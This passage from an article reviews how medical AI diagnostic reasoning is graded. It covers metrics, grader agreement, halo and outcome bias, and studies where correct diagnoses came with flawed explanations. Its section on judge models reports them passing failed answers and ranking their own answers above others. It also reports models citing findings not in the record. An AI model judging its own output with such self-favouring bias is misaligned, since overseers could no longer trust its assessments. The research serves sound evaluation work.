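Several benchmarks use the reference in this way. *MedConsultBench* (2026) instructs its judge model to compare a system's reasoning with the reference diagnosis and the key findings of the case. *EviDx* (2026) uses a predefined list of reference evidence and checks first whether the system retrieved each item, then whether it used the item in its final reasoning. The two checks distinguish a system that never ordered a scan from one that ordered it but didn't use the result. However, a system gets no credit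 for findings that support a reasonable alternative diagnosis unless they are also on the list.

In the benchmark of Feng and colleagues, it is logically impossible for the evidence to support a wrong diagnosis. They mark a point in each case before which no diagnosis has enough support and after which the evidence rules out every wrong one. This design can reveal lucky guesses, as intended, but it cannot include a careful argument that leads to the wrong disease.

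Wrong answers can still earn partial marks when graders use a reference, as MedGemma-27B's did in MedThink-Bench, since many findings fit several diseases.

For full evidence marks in ROUNDS-Bench, the judge model must find the evidence "fully consistent with the diagnosis", but the instruction doesn't specify whose diagnosis. At least 4% of DeepSeek-v3's answers got full marks for evidence but not for the diagnosis. Those answers could have given wrong diagnoses that their evidence supported, or partially correct ones, such as "pneumonia" for *Legionella* pneumonia, where the same evidence would support both diagnoses.

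Using the system's own diagnosis has a drawback too, because graders can be too lenient. If a system diagnosed pneumonia in the woman with the hip replacement, it could cite her breathlessness, her age and her recent hospital stay. All three are real and consistent with pneumonia, but her chart as a whole points to embolism. Graders can avoid this by judging whether the chart supports the system's diagnosis better than other diagnoses before they see the reference diagnosis. Making the judgement first also protects against outcome bias.

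Some rubrics mix accuracy and evidence quality within a single score. *CLExEval* (2026) has separate marks for the use of evidence and the depth of the justification, but its top mark for "diagnostic precision" also requires the diagnosis to be well justified. A correct diagnosis with poor reasons can therefore lose marks on all three scales, and readers can't tell from the scores how often the diagnosis was correct.

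### Four ways to report the result

Researchers who have both marks for every patient can publish the whole table or reduce it to a single number. The common ways of reducing it treat systems A and B differently.

| Single number | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct diagnoses that have good evidence (conditional rate) | 79% | 50% |
| Share of all answers that pass on both (joint rate) | 55% | 35% |
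| Average of accuracy and evidence, weighted equally | 65% | 65% |

A weighted average gives the systems the same score, whatever the weights. If accuracy has weight *w*, the result is *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *e*, which depends only on the two averages that the systems share. Averaging also allows good evidence to offset a wrong diagnosis.

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted sum to train models to diagnose heart disease from intensive care records. An answer earns up to 1 point for its format, 1 for correct diagnoses and 2 for reasoning that follows from the record. A correctly formatted answer with the wrong diagnoses and perfectly grounded reasoning earns 3 points, while one with the right diagnoses and reasoning that contradicts the record earns 2. That can make sense in training, where the researchers wanted to emphasise evidence, but a hospital wouldn't want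 to use such a score to choose a system.

The conditional rate is the share of correct diagnoses that come with good reasons. For *TrustMed-RL* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 200 simulated consultations in which an automated grader had accepted the diagnosis as correct or largely correct. They rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 on three criteria: interpretation of the findings, use of new evidence, and grounding. In 134 consultations (67%), every rating was at least 4. In 18 (9%), at least one rating was 1 or 2. The other 48 had a lowest rating of 3, so the conditional rate is 67% if a 3 counts as a failure and 91% if it counts as a pass.

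A conditional rate excludes wrong diagnoses, so it can improve while the system gets worse. If System A misdiagnosed the 15 patients it had previously diagnosed correctly without good evidence, its conditional rate would rise from 79% to 100% and its accuracy would fall from 70% to 55%.

Tamo and colleagues tested a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 1,000 cases, and a separate program checked whether its reasoning followed from the patient's record. Their results show how much the conditional rate can leave out. The "correct" and "wrong but grounded" columns below are calculated from their published rates.

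| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Correct | Correct and grounded | Grounded share of correct | Wrong but grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 44% | 31.8% | 72.5% | 34% |
| Trained for grounding only | 46% | 37.9% | 82.2% | 39% |
| Trained for grounding and correctness | 70% | 61.6% | 87.5% | 24% |

The two trained versions have similar conditional rates, 82.2% and 87.5%, but the version trained for both goals gave far more diagnoses that were both correct and grounded. Training for grounding alone made the model better at reasoning from the record but not much better at identifying the disease, and the share of wrong diagnoses with grounded reasoning rose from about 34% to 39%.

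Tamo and colleagues attribute the rise from 72.5% to 82.2% mainly to a fall in the number of correct predictions, but their own figures imply that the share of predictions that were correct rose slightly. The program also checks only whether the reasoning matches the record, so some "grounded" reasoning may consist of true findings that don't favour the stated diagnosis.

Conditional rates are also hard to compare between systems, because each system is right about a different set of patients. The more accurate system probably gets more of the difficult cases right, and those diagnoses are harder to justify. *MedGuideX* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing its 9-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.0 only on 30 cases that both diagnosed correctly. A physician who didn't know which model had written each answer preferred the smaller model's reasoning in 76.9% of comparisons, excluding ties.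 The comparison is fair for those 30 cases, but they are probably easier than average, and the result doesn't cover either model's reasoning when its diagnosis is wrong.

The joint rate is the safest single number for a hospital that wants both a correct diagnosis and reasons its doctors can check, because neither can make up for the lack of the other. But the joint rate doesn't show why the other answers failed. System A's joint rate of 55% leaves 45 failures, and a developer would need to know that 25 of them had both the wrong diagnosis and poor evidence, while 15 needed only better reasons.

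Only the full table preserves all of this, and it takes little extra space because readers can reconstruct it from accuracy, the rate of good evidence and the joint rate. Rates based on its small cells are imprecise and need caution. If a system gives 5 supported wrong diagnoses in 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. Readers also need to know what threshold the graders used for good evidence, as the ratings in *TrustMed-RL* show.

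### A composite score: PrIME-LLM

Some researchers combine more than two scores into one. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions covered differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous reasoning. The researchers switched off optional reasoning settings.

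To get a model's PrIME-LLM score, they draw its five accuracies on a radar chart, with one axis for each area, and join the points into a pentagon. The score is the area of this pentagon divided by the area for a perfect model. Each pair of neighbouring axes forms a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so

score = (*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₃*p*₄ + *p*₄*p*₅ + *p*₅*p*₁) ÷ 5

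where *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the accuracies in their order around the chart.

Grok 4 had the highest score, 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.64. (Gemini 1.5 Flash is last in the abstract, but Claude 3.5 Haiku is last in the results section.) Models their developers had optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, and the others averaged 0.67. Overall accuracy varied less, from 0.81 to 0.90, and Rao and colleagues conclude that it obscures important differences between models.

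Most of the wider spread probably comes from the formula. If a model has the same accuracy *p* in all five areas, its score is *p*². Squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, so a 9-point gap becomes a 15-point gap. The published gap between the two models is 14 points. The two measures also rank the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

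Rao and colleagues chose the area enclosed on the chart because they wanted to reward balanced performance, but it doesn't always do so. A model with 80% accuracy on every axis scores 0.64. Another model also averages 80%, with 50% on two axes and 100% on the other three, but its score depends on the order of the axes. If its two weak axes are next to each other, it scores 0.65, slightly more than the balanced model. If they are apart, it scores 0.60.

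Statisticians knew about this problem before PrIME-LLM. In *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety*, Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues (2020) compared dietary oils and fats by their effects on four blood fats, and got different areas when they reordered the axes. They recommend a spie chart, in which each score is the radius of its own slice. With equal slices, the relative area is the average of the squared scores, so the order doesn't affect it. But squaring favours uneven performance even more. The balanced model would still score 0.64, while the uneven one would score 0.70. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) describes another design, which adds axes so that each score contributes the same area wherever it appears.

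Any single area also hides which score is low. Daly and colleagues found that combining the benefits and harms of psoriasis treatments in one area masked critical information about safety, so they recommend plotting the two separately.

The PrIME-LLM score hides a similar weakness. According to Medical Economics, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time with complete information, but they often had failure rates above 80% on differential diagnosis questions, where any answer that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure. The accuracies on the chart show much less of this gap because they evidently give partial credit for incomplete lists. After adjusting for other factors, Rao and colleagues found that accuracy was only about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. A doctor who wants help working out what else could be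 wrong with a patient would learn more from the failure rate on differential diagnosis than from an overall score of 0.78.

None of the five areas measures the evidence a model gives for its diagnosis. The graders compared the model's answers with the manual's answer key, so a model that chose every correct answer would score 1 even if it justified each one with an invented test result.

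## Who grades, and how far graders agree

The four-way table of outcomes assumes that the mark for the diagnosis doesn't influence the mark for the evidence. But people who rate several qualities of the same thing tend to let one overall impression affect every mark. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on it from as early as 1920. A grader who knows that a diagnosis is right may forgive a weak argument for it, and one who has just read a fluent argument may accept its wrong diagnosis.

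The halo effect can hide the pattern that the table is meant to show. System B, one of the two hypothetical systems compared earlier, often gave poor evidence for correct diagnoses and good evidence for wrong ones. If graders pass the poor evidence behind 20 of its correct diagnoses and fail the good evidence behind 20 of its wrong ones, its table becomes identical to System A's. The share of answers with good evidence stays at 60%, so neither average would reveal the mistake.

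### Physicians who know the outcome

In *Using case vignettes*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) tested outcome bias in medical graders, whom the experiments described earlier did not include. They sent 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners four descriptions of a patient and the care that patient received. Each description ended at random with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. The table gives the share of physicians who rated the care as adequate in three of the cases.

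| Case, with the quality of care set in advance | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A bad outcome roughly halved physicians' approval of the good care, and a good outcome raised their ratings of the poor care. In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no clear difference. Physicians who read that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, while those who read no outcome put it at 15%. Years of experience didn't affect the ratings.

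Someone who grades a model's reasoning when they already know the reference diagnosis is in much the same position as the physicians who knew the outcome. The comparison is inexact because those physicians were judging other doctors' care, and a bad outcome isn't the same as a wrong diagnosis.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually check graders by having two of them mark the same answers. The share of identical marks can be misleading, because two graders who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

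kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians each mark 100 justifications as sound or flawed.

| | Second physician: sound | Second physician: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **First physician: sound** | 70 | 10 |
| **First physician: flawed** | 10 | 10 |

The two graders agree on 80 of the 100. But each marks 80% as sound, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

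Kappa also depends on how common flaws are. If each physician had marked half the justifications as flawed and they still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6.

### Agreement about GPT-4V's explanations

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited nine physicians from different specialties to grade GPT-4V's answers to 207 image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians marked the model's image description, medical knowledge and reasoning as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and found flaws behind many of its correct answers. Most questions had only one grader, but the 34 in general internal medicine had two.

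| Part of the explanation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Description of the image | 0.470 |
| Medical knowledge | 0.562 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.698 |

With only 34 questions, each kappa could easily be off by 0.3, so the order of the three is uncertain. If agreement really was lowest for the image descriptions, that is a problem, because the physicians found most of GPT-4V's flaws there.

The kappa for reasoning may overstate how well the physicians judged it. They read the official answer before grading, and the guidelines defined "incorrect" reasoning partly as reasoning that leads to an incorrect conclusion. Two physicians who both know an answer is wrong will therefore tend to agree that its reasoning is wrong. Kappa doesn't show whether they agreed for this reason or because each judged the argument independently.

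Jin and colleagues also had each physician answer the questions before grading GPT-4V. In specialties where the physician answered more accurately, they also reported more hidden flaws (rank correlation 0.917). A physician who knows more can probably spot more mistakes, in which case the weaker graders missed some and the overall count of flaws is too low. But the study covered only nine specialties, with one main grader each, so the pattern could also reflect differences between the specialties' questions.

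A similar doubt applies to judge models, the language models that researchers use to grade other models' output. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model that can't tell if an answer is correct can reliably judge the reasoning behind it. The paper treats flawed reasoning with a correct answer as the most critical case.

### CLExEval: fluent answers and lenient judges

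*CLExEval*, published in June 2026, compared human graders with judge models on the same answers. Its panel of two licensed physicians and two senior interns took 40 published cases of rare diseases and made five versions of each. The first kept the complete text, the second left out the name of the diagnosis, and the other three left out progressively more of the important clues. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, diagnosed every version, which produced 400 answers. Two members of the panel marked each answer on seven scales from 0 to 1, giving 5,600 marks in all.

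The graders agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.802. This statistic measures agreement between marks on a scale, and a value of 1 would mean that the marks varied only because the answers did. But one figure covers all seven scales, so we can't tell from it whether the graders agreed less about reasoning than about diagnoses.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the complete texts, which could still name the disease, to 32.5% on the versions with the fewest clues. Its writing hardly suffered, and on those versions the panel gave it an average of 0.881 for communication but 0.453 for diagnostic precision. Its mark for depth of justification never fell below 0.50, even when the diagnosis was wrong. Some of those justifications may have been reasonable arguments for the wrong disease, or their fluency may have swayed the panel. Because the same people marked all seven scales,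 the results can't separate these two explanations.

To test four judge models, the researchers collected 142 failures, answers that the panel had marked 0.25 or lower. Each judge received the case, the rubric, the complete answer and the reference diagnosis. The table shows how often each judge gave a failure a passing mark of 0.75 or more.

| Judge model | Failures passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
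| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |

In one case, a newborn had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT diagnosed duodenal atresia, a blockage slightly further along, in a confident and well-organised answer. The human graders scored the diagnosis 0, but the judge models scored it 1, even though they were given the correct diagnosis.

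GPT-4o-mini marked reasoning much more leniently than diagnoses, passing 97.0% of the answers with poor differential reasoning but only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses. It could compare the diagnosis with a reference, but for the reasoning it had only general descriptions of good work, such as a "fully systematic" differential.

The leniency may also arise because a judge model that reads the whole output gives wrong answers credit for mentioning the correct diagnosis in their reasoning. Of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong answers, 59 did so, perhaps because the prompt had asked for three to five candidates.

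The test contains only failures, so a judge model that failed every answer would have had a perfect record. Researchers also need to know how many good answers each judge rejects. Current models may do better than the judges tested, since three of those are very small and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024.

### Whether longer answers earn higher marks

*CLExEval* uses the term "verbosity bias" for GPT-4o-mini's loss of diagnostic accuracy as cases got shorter and contained fewer clues. This finding doesn't show whether graders prefer longer answers.

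Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how the rankings AI models give to medical answers vary with answer length. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while caring for patients. The same models then ranked all the answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after adjusting for which model wrote it. In simulated consultations, the rise was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

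Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, since they can cover more of what a doctor needs. Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished their physician review, so they couldn't say how much of the higher ranking was due to bias.

Answer length may affect scores less when the judge has a detailed answer key. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) studied written exams and found that small judge models gave nearly the same scores as the most expensive ones and didn't favour long answers. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. An exam rubric specifies what a good answer to that question contains and how many points each part is worth, and nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer. The judges in CLExEval had no comparable rubric for the reasoning, which may be why they did so much worse.

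### Checking a judge model against people

Researchers usually validate a judge model by comparing its scores with experts' scores on the same answers. Zhou and colleagues did this in MedThink-Bench for explanations from twelve models. When the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the experts' list of reasoning steps, its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the model tested. Without the list, the correlation was 0.01 to 0.27.

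Human grading took about 62 hours, compared with about five for a judge model. But according to the paper's methods, the experts, like the judge, checked for the steps on the list. The high correlations may therefore show that the judge can find a listed step in an explanation, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar argument is sound.

Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. If a judge model added 20 points to every expert mark, the correlation would still be perfect. Zhou and colleagues had ten judge models score the same explanations by Llama-3.3-70B. The seven larger models gave average scores of 52% to 55%, while the three small Llama models gave averages of 70% to 89%.

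Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same problem in a study of 12 judge models and 2,377 student essays. On essays marked out of 1,000, the judges had similar correlations with human marks (0.47 to 0.56), but the strictest judge's average mark was 219 points lower than the most lenient judge's. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted marks by up to 133 points. Averaging repeated marks from one judge made them more stable but no more accurate. These were school essays, but a medical benchmark with a pass mark for good evidence could have the same problem, because a stricter judge would move answers from the top row of the four-way table to the bottom.

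*Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* tested automated grading on real hospital notes at New York University and the University of Cincinnati. Clinicians graded the differential and the explanation on three Revised-IDEA levels, and their marks had intraclass correlations between 0.77 and 0.84. The researchers then trained models on notes from 2020 and 2021 and tested the best ones on notes from 2023.

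The researchers measured performance with the AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random note with a given grade above a random note without it. Guessing would score 0.5. At the New York hospital, a model trained on local notes scored 0.87 for recognising the lowest grade of differential and 0.89 for the highest. On the older notes, it scored only 0.57 for the middle grade, so the researchers gave that grade to any note the model put in neither of the other two. They also merged the two lower grades for explanations, because the models couldn't identify them reliably.

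The results were weaker at Cincinnati, where the language model scored 0.75 for recognising a good explanation. For the differential, a program that counted diagnoses and looked for ranking words did better than the language model. The researchers intend these tools for feedback to doctors in training, not for high-stakes assessment. They used small, specialised models, so their results are weak evidence of what a current general model could do. The middle grades were the hardest to recognise, which a single overall accuracy figure could have hidden.

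### Models that grade their own answers

A judge model may also favour answers that it wrote itself. To measure this self-preference, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

A lower rank is better, so a positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. They all ranked the same answer, so its quality can't explain the difference. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

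Claude Opus 5's self-preference was only 0.97, but that was close to the maximum possible because the other judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first almost every time.

Comparing marks instead of ranks can reverse the result of a test for whether a judge favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. The low marks probably reflect harsh marking overall. The same problem affects the self-preference test in *CLExEval*, where HuatuoGPT gave its own answers an average of 0.882 and the other judges gave them 0.786. HuatuoGPT also passed every failing answer it marked, so the gap may only show that it marked all answers generously.

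The main experiment hid the author of each answer from the judges. Showing the names slightly reduced the preference, by 0.09 places. The judges were therefore probably responding to something in the answers, such as a familiar style, so hiding the names is a weak safeguard.

This matters for ROUNDS-Bench, in which DeepSeek-v3 was both the judge and one of the 15 models tested. It also helped turn the original texts into the structured cases. Zhan and colleagues hid the models' names from the judge and fixed its settings so that it would give the same marks each time, but neither step rules out self-preference. In the paper's main table, DeepSeek-v3's evidence score is less than two percentage points below the best, so even a slight preference could have changed the ranking. Ansari's experiment didn't include a DeepSeek model, so the size of any preference is unknown. Zhan and colleagues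 acknowledge that having expert clinicians check the marks would strengthen their conclusions.

A cheaper check is to repeat the grading with a second judge model. *Health-SCORE* (2026) did this with GPT-4.1 and o3 and reached the same conclusions with both. However, OpenAI made both judges and GPT-5, which wrote the answers, so the check couldn't reveal a preference that OpenAI's models share. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, judges ranked answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than other judges did, although this includes each judge's preference for its own answers. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several companies. It would also help to exclude each model's grades for its own answers.

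### Keeping the two marks apart

The most reliable protection against the halo effect is to use separate graders. One group compares the diagnoses with the reference, and another marks the evidence without seeing the reference. A single group can instead mark the evidence before seeing the reference. Its members will still form their own opinion of the diagnosis from the case, but they will base it on the same information the system had.

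Fixed anchors, which are written descriptions of what earns each mark, help graders apply the same standard. They protect against the halo effect only if they leave out the reference diagnosis. For a justification marked from 0 to 2, they might be:

- **2:** every cited finding is in the chart, and together the findings favour the stated diagnosis over its main rivals.
- **1:** the findings are in the chart, but they fit a rival equally well.
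- **0:** at least one finding is not in the chart, or the findings favour a rival.

Sample answers with agreed marks make the standard more concrete and can help correct a judge model that is too strict or too lenient. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that this kind of correction can fix. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each version change revealed four of the five shifts in strictness.

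Judge models also show a halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that they tend to give similar marks on every scale, even when an answer is clearly weaker on some. When Sunkavalli asked for each mark in a separate request, the effect fell by half. Separate requests cost more, and the judge still sees the diagnosis.

Hiding the reference is also harder with judge models than with people. In MedThink-Bench, the judge gave inflated marks unless it had the experts' reasoning steps, but a list of reasons for diagnosing embolism gives away the answer. One possible solution is to write a list for each plausible diagnosis. For the woman with the hip replacement, the judge would receive the findings for and against both embolism and pneumonia, with no indication of which she had. A physician would have to write these lists without knowing her scan result, and every case would need several.

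## Findings when the whole case is supplied

In most published tests, the system receives the complete case at the start, including the history, the examination and any test results or images. It doesn't have to decide what to ask or which tests to order, so a flaw in its justification comes from how it read or used the information.

### GPT-4V and the Image Challenge

Jin and colleagues produced one of the first estimates of how often a correct answer comes with a flawed explanation. They gave GPT-4V 207 questions from a quiz called the Image Challenge in October 2023 and March 2024. They asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each in a separate section.

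GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians who worked without reference material. That difference could easily be due to chance. When the physicians could search the internet, they scored 95.2%.

In 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers, the physicians found a flaw in at least one section. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, had the same cause.

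These percentages imply that about 60 of the 169 correct answers had a flaw. Only 109 of the 207 answers, or 53%, were both correct and free of flaws, well below the 81.6% accuracy.

Some of the flaws may be small. The physicians could mark a section "partially correct" for missing a minor detail, and the prompt had asked GPT-4V to be concise. Graders also agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so the study can't show whether doctors would do better than 35.5%.

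### Image reading in newer models

In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) divided answers into the same three parts and tested 11 newer models on 7,031 questions from four existing datasets. A model that misreads an image will probably also recall the wrong facts, so they corrected the earlier parts before testing the later ones. They gave the model a reference description of the image to test its medical knowledge, then added reference knowledge to test its reasoning.

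| Model | Accuracy | Errors in image description | Errors in knowledge | Errors in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 67.2% | 47.2% | 12.5% | 4.7% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |

Image description was the weakest part for all 11 models. Unlike Jin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues report errors across all answers, but the earlier method for finding limits from two averages still works. Qwen3-VL-Plus got 67.2% of answers correct and gave a faulty description in 47.2%, so at least 14.4% of its answers were correct despite a faulty description (67.2% + 47.2% − 100%). That is about a fifth of its correct answers.

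By the same arithmetic, between 7% and 32% of Gemini-3-Flash's correct answers came with a faulty description. GPT-4V's 27.2% falls inside that range, so although Gemini-3-Flash may well describe images better than GPT-4V did, we can't establish that from these figures.

The error rates also depend on reference descriptions that Qwen3.5-Plus wrote. Another Qwen model checked that each description supported the right answer, but a description can do that and still be wrong about the image. Some of the "errors" may therefore be cases in which the tested model described the image more accurately than the reference did.

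*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 720 cases from a European radiology teaching collection, with about eight images per case and references written by radiologists. The researchers removed questions that several text-only models could all answer without the images. Claude-4.6-Opus scored 57.2%, Gemini-3-Pro 55.3% and GPT-5.2 54.9%. These scores don't mean that the models are worse than GPT-4V, because removing those questions made the test harder.

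Yao and colleagues also labelled 202 reasoning steps and found errors in 44, of which 34 involved reading the images and 10 involved reasoning. Giving models the radiologists' descriptions of the images raised accuracy, while giving them descriptions they had written themselves raised it only slightly or lowered it. These results are consistent with models reasoning fairly well from findings but often starting with the wrong ones.

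Results were worse for electrocardiograms. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians rated the explanations GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave for their readings of electrocardiogram images in a test of detecting heart attacks. They rated 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations completely incorrect and 2 fully correct. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37 explanations, they rated 20 completely incorrect and 12 fully correct.

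The best model can also depend on which aspect of the evidence a grader scores. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a test of 15 models that graded each model's reasoning by breaking it into single clinical facts. GPT-5 recalled the most reference facts, with a score of 0.599. Gemini 3 Pro recalled fewer (0.527) but had the lowest hallucination score, 0.085. A doctor's preference between the two would depend on whether omissions or invented findings worried them more.

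### Rheumatoid arthritis

Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, report a much wider gap between correct diagnoses and correct reasoning. They collected the symptoms of 160 patients at an Indian hospital and asked six models whether each of 60 test patients had rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The best setup was right about 95% of the time, but medical experts judged nearly 68% of the reasoning incorrect.

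The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because 85% of the patients in the full dataset had the disease.

The reasoning figure is based on experts' ratings of explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. The table gives results for the two models that the researchers tested in four arrangements. Some arrangements added records of earlier patients or had several copies of the model check the answer.

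| Arrangement | Gemini 2.0 Flash: diagnosis right | Gemini 2.0 Flash: reasoning correct | GPT-4o: diagnosis right | GPT-4o: reasoning correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| With earlier patients' records | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Two copies | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Three copies | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

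Of the 80 diagnoses, 71 were right, but only 24 of the 80 explanations were correct, so at least 47 of the right diagnoses had flawed explanations. These totals cover only ten patients, each diagnosed eight times. The experts also graded strictly. If explanations with only minor flaws count as acceptable, Gemini's result in the first row rises from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10.

A bigger problem is that the models gave their diagnoses and their explanations in response to separate instructions. The first told them to give only the diagnostic label. The second, printed in the paper's appendix, supplied a diagnosis and asked for reasons based on a list of twelve factors. The experts were therefore judging arguments for a diagnosis the model had been given, and those arguments might have little to do with how it made its own.

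In one explanation rated as having a major flaw, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed a 45-year-old woman's joint pain, which got worse with activity and better with rest, as a reason to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis. According to the factors in the model's own instructions, this pattern counts against the diagnosis, because rheumatoid arthritis pain gets better with activity and worse with rest. The model also cited "a prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis", although her form mentioned only earlier pain and swelling. It may have taken this from the diagnosis in the prompt.

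### Clinical reasoning graphs

In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) compared the structure of explanations rather than marking each one as good or bad. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each diagnosed 50 difficult published cases under three prompts, which gave 750 written explanations.

GPT-5.4 turned each explanation into a graph of linked points, which include findings and diagnoses. A link shows that a finding supports a diagnosis, counts against it or helps to separate it from another. In one example, a model first favours idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, lung scarring with no known cause, at 60%. It then notes nodules and swollen lymph nodes, which count against that diagnosis and support sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and changes its answer. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against the original text and found 98.4% of the links correct.

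Patel then scored the similarity of pairs of graphs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.488 when two models both diagnosed the same case correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patel concludes that accuracy doesn't capture how a model reasons.

That conclusion may be right, but the similarity score is weak evidence for it because it barely registers medical content. It is a weighted average of five parts. Two of them, the pattern of links and the share of links that separate rival diagnoses, have a combined weight of 45%. Nearly all graphs score highly on both, at about 0.88 and 0.98, so these two parts alone contribute

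0.35 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.406

to a typical score of about 0.46. The overlap in actual findings and diagnoses contributes about 0.3% of the total. When Patel shuffled the labels on the graphs, so that a "swollen calf" might become a "headache", the average similarity was 0.466, slightly higher than the 0.456 between real graphs of clinically similar cases.

Two arguments can therefore score as similar on this measure even if one cites the right findings and the other the wrong ones. Similarity also doesn't measure an argument's quality, since two doctors can reach the same correct diagnosis through different sound arguments. Patel acknowledges much of this and limits the claim to what the graphs can detect.

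One prompt did change the explanations by asking the model to summarise the problem, test each diagnosis against the evidence and then defend or revise it. The resulting graphs contained about a third more of the links and patterns that separate one diagnosis from another. A doctor reading such an explanation would find more reasons why the alternatives were less likely, although Patel didn't measure whether those reasons were good.

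### How EvidenceRL scores grounding

*EvidenceRL*, the earlier example of a weighted-sum training reward, measures the content directly. Tamo and colleagues used 3,700 heart patients' records for training and 1,000 for testing, and removed the sections that stated the final diagnosis. Each model listed five diagnoses in order and gave reasons for each.

To score the reasons, they used a program trained for natural language inference, which means judging how one text bears on another. The program reads part of the record and the model's reasoning, then estimates the probability that the record implies the reasoning and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is

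grounding = probability of implication − probability of contradiction

and runs from −1 to 1. A whole intensive care record is too long for the program, so it reads the patient's complaint and history together with one other section at a time, such as the physical examination or the imaging. The final score is the one furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.

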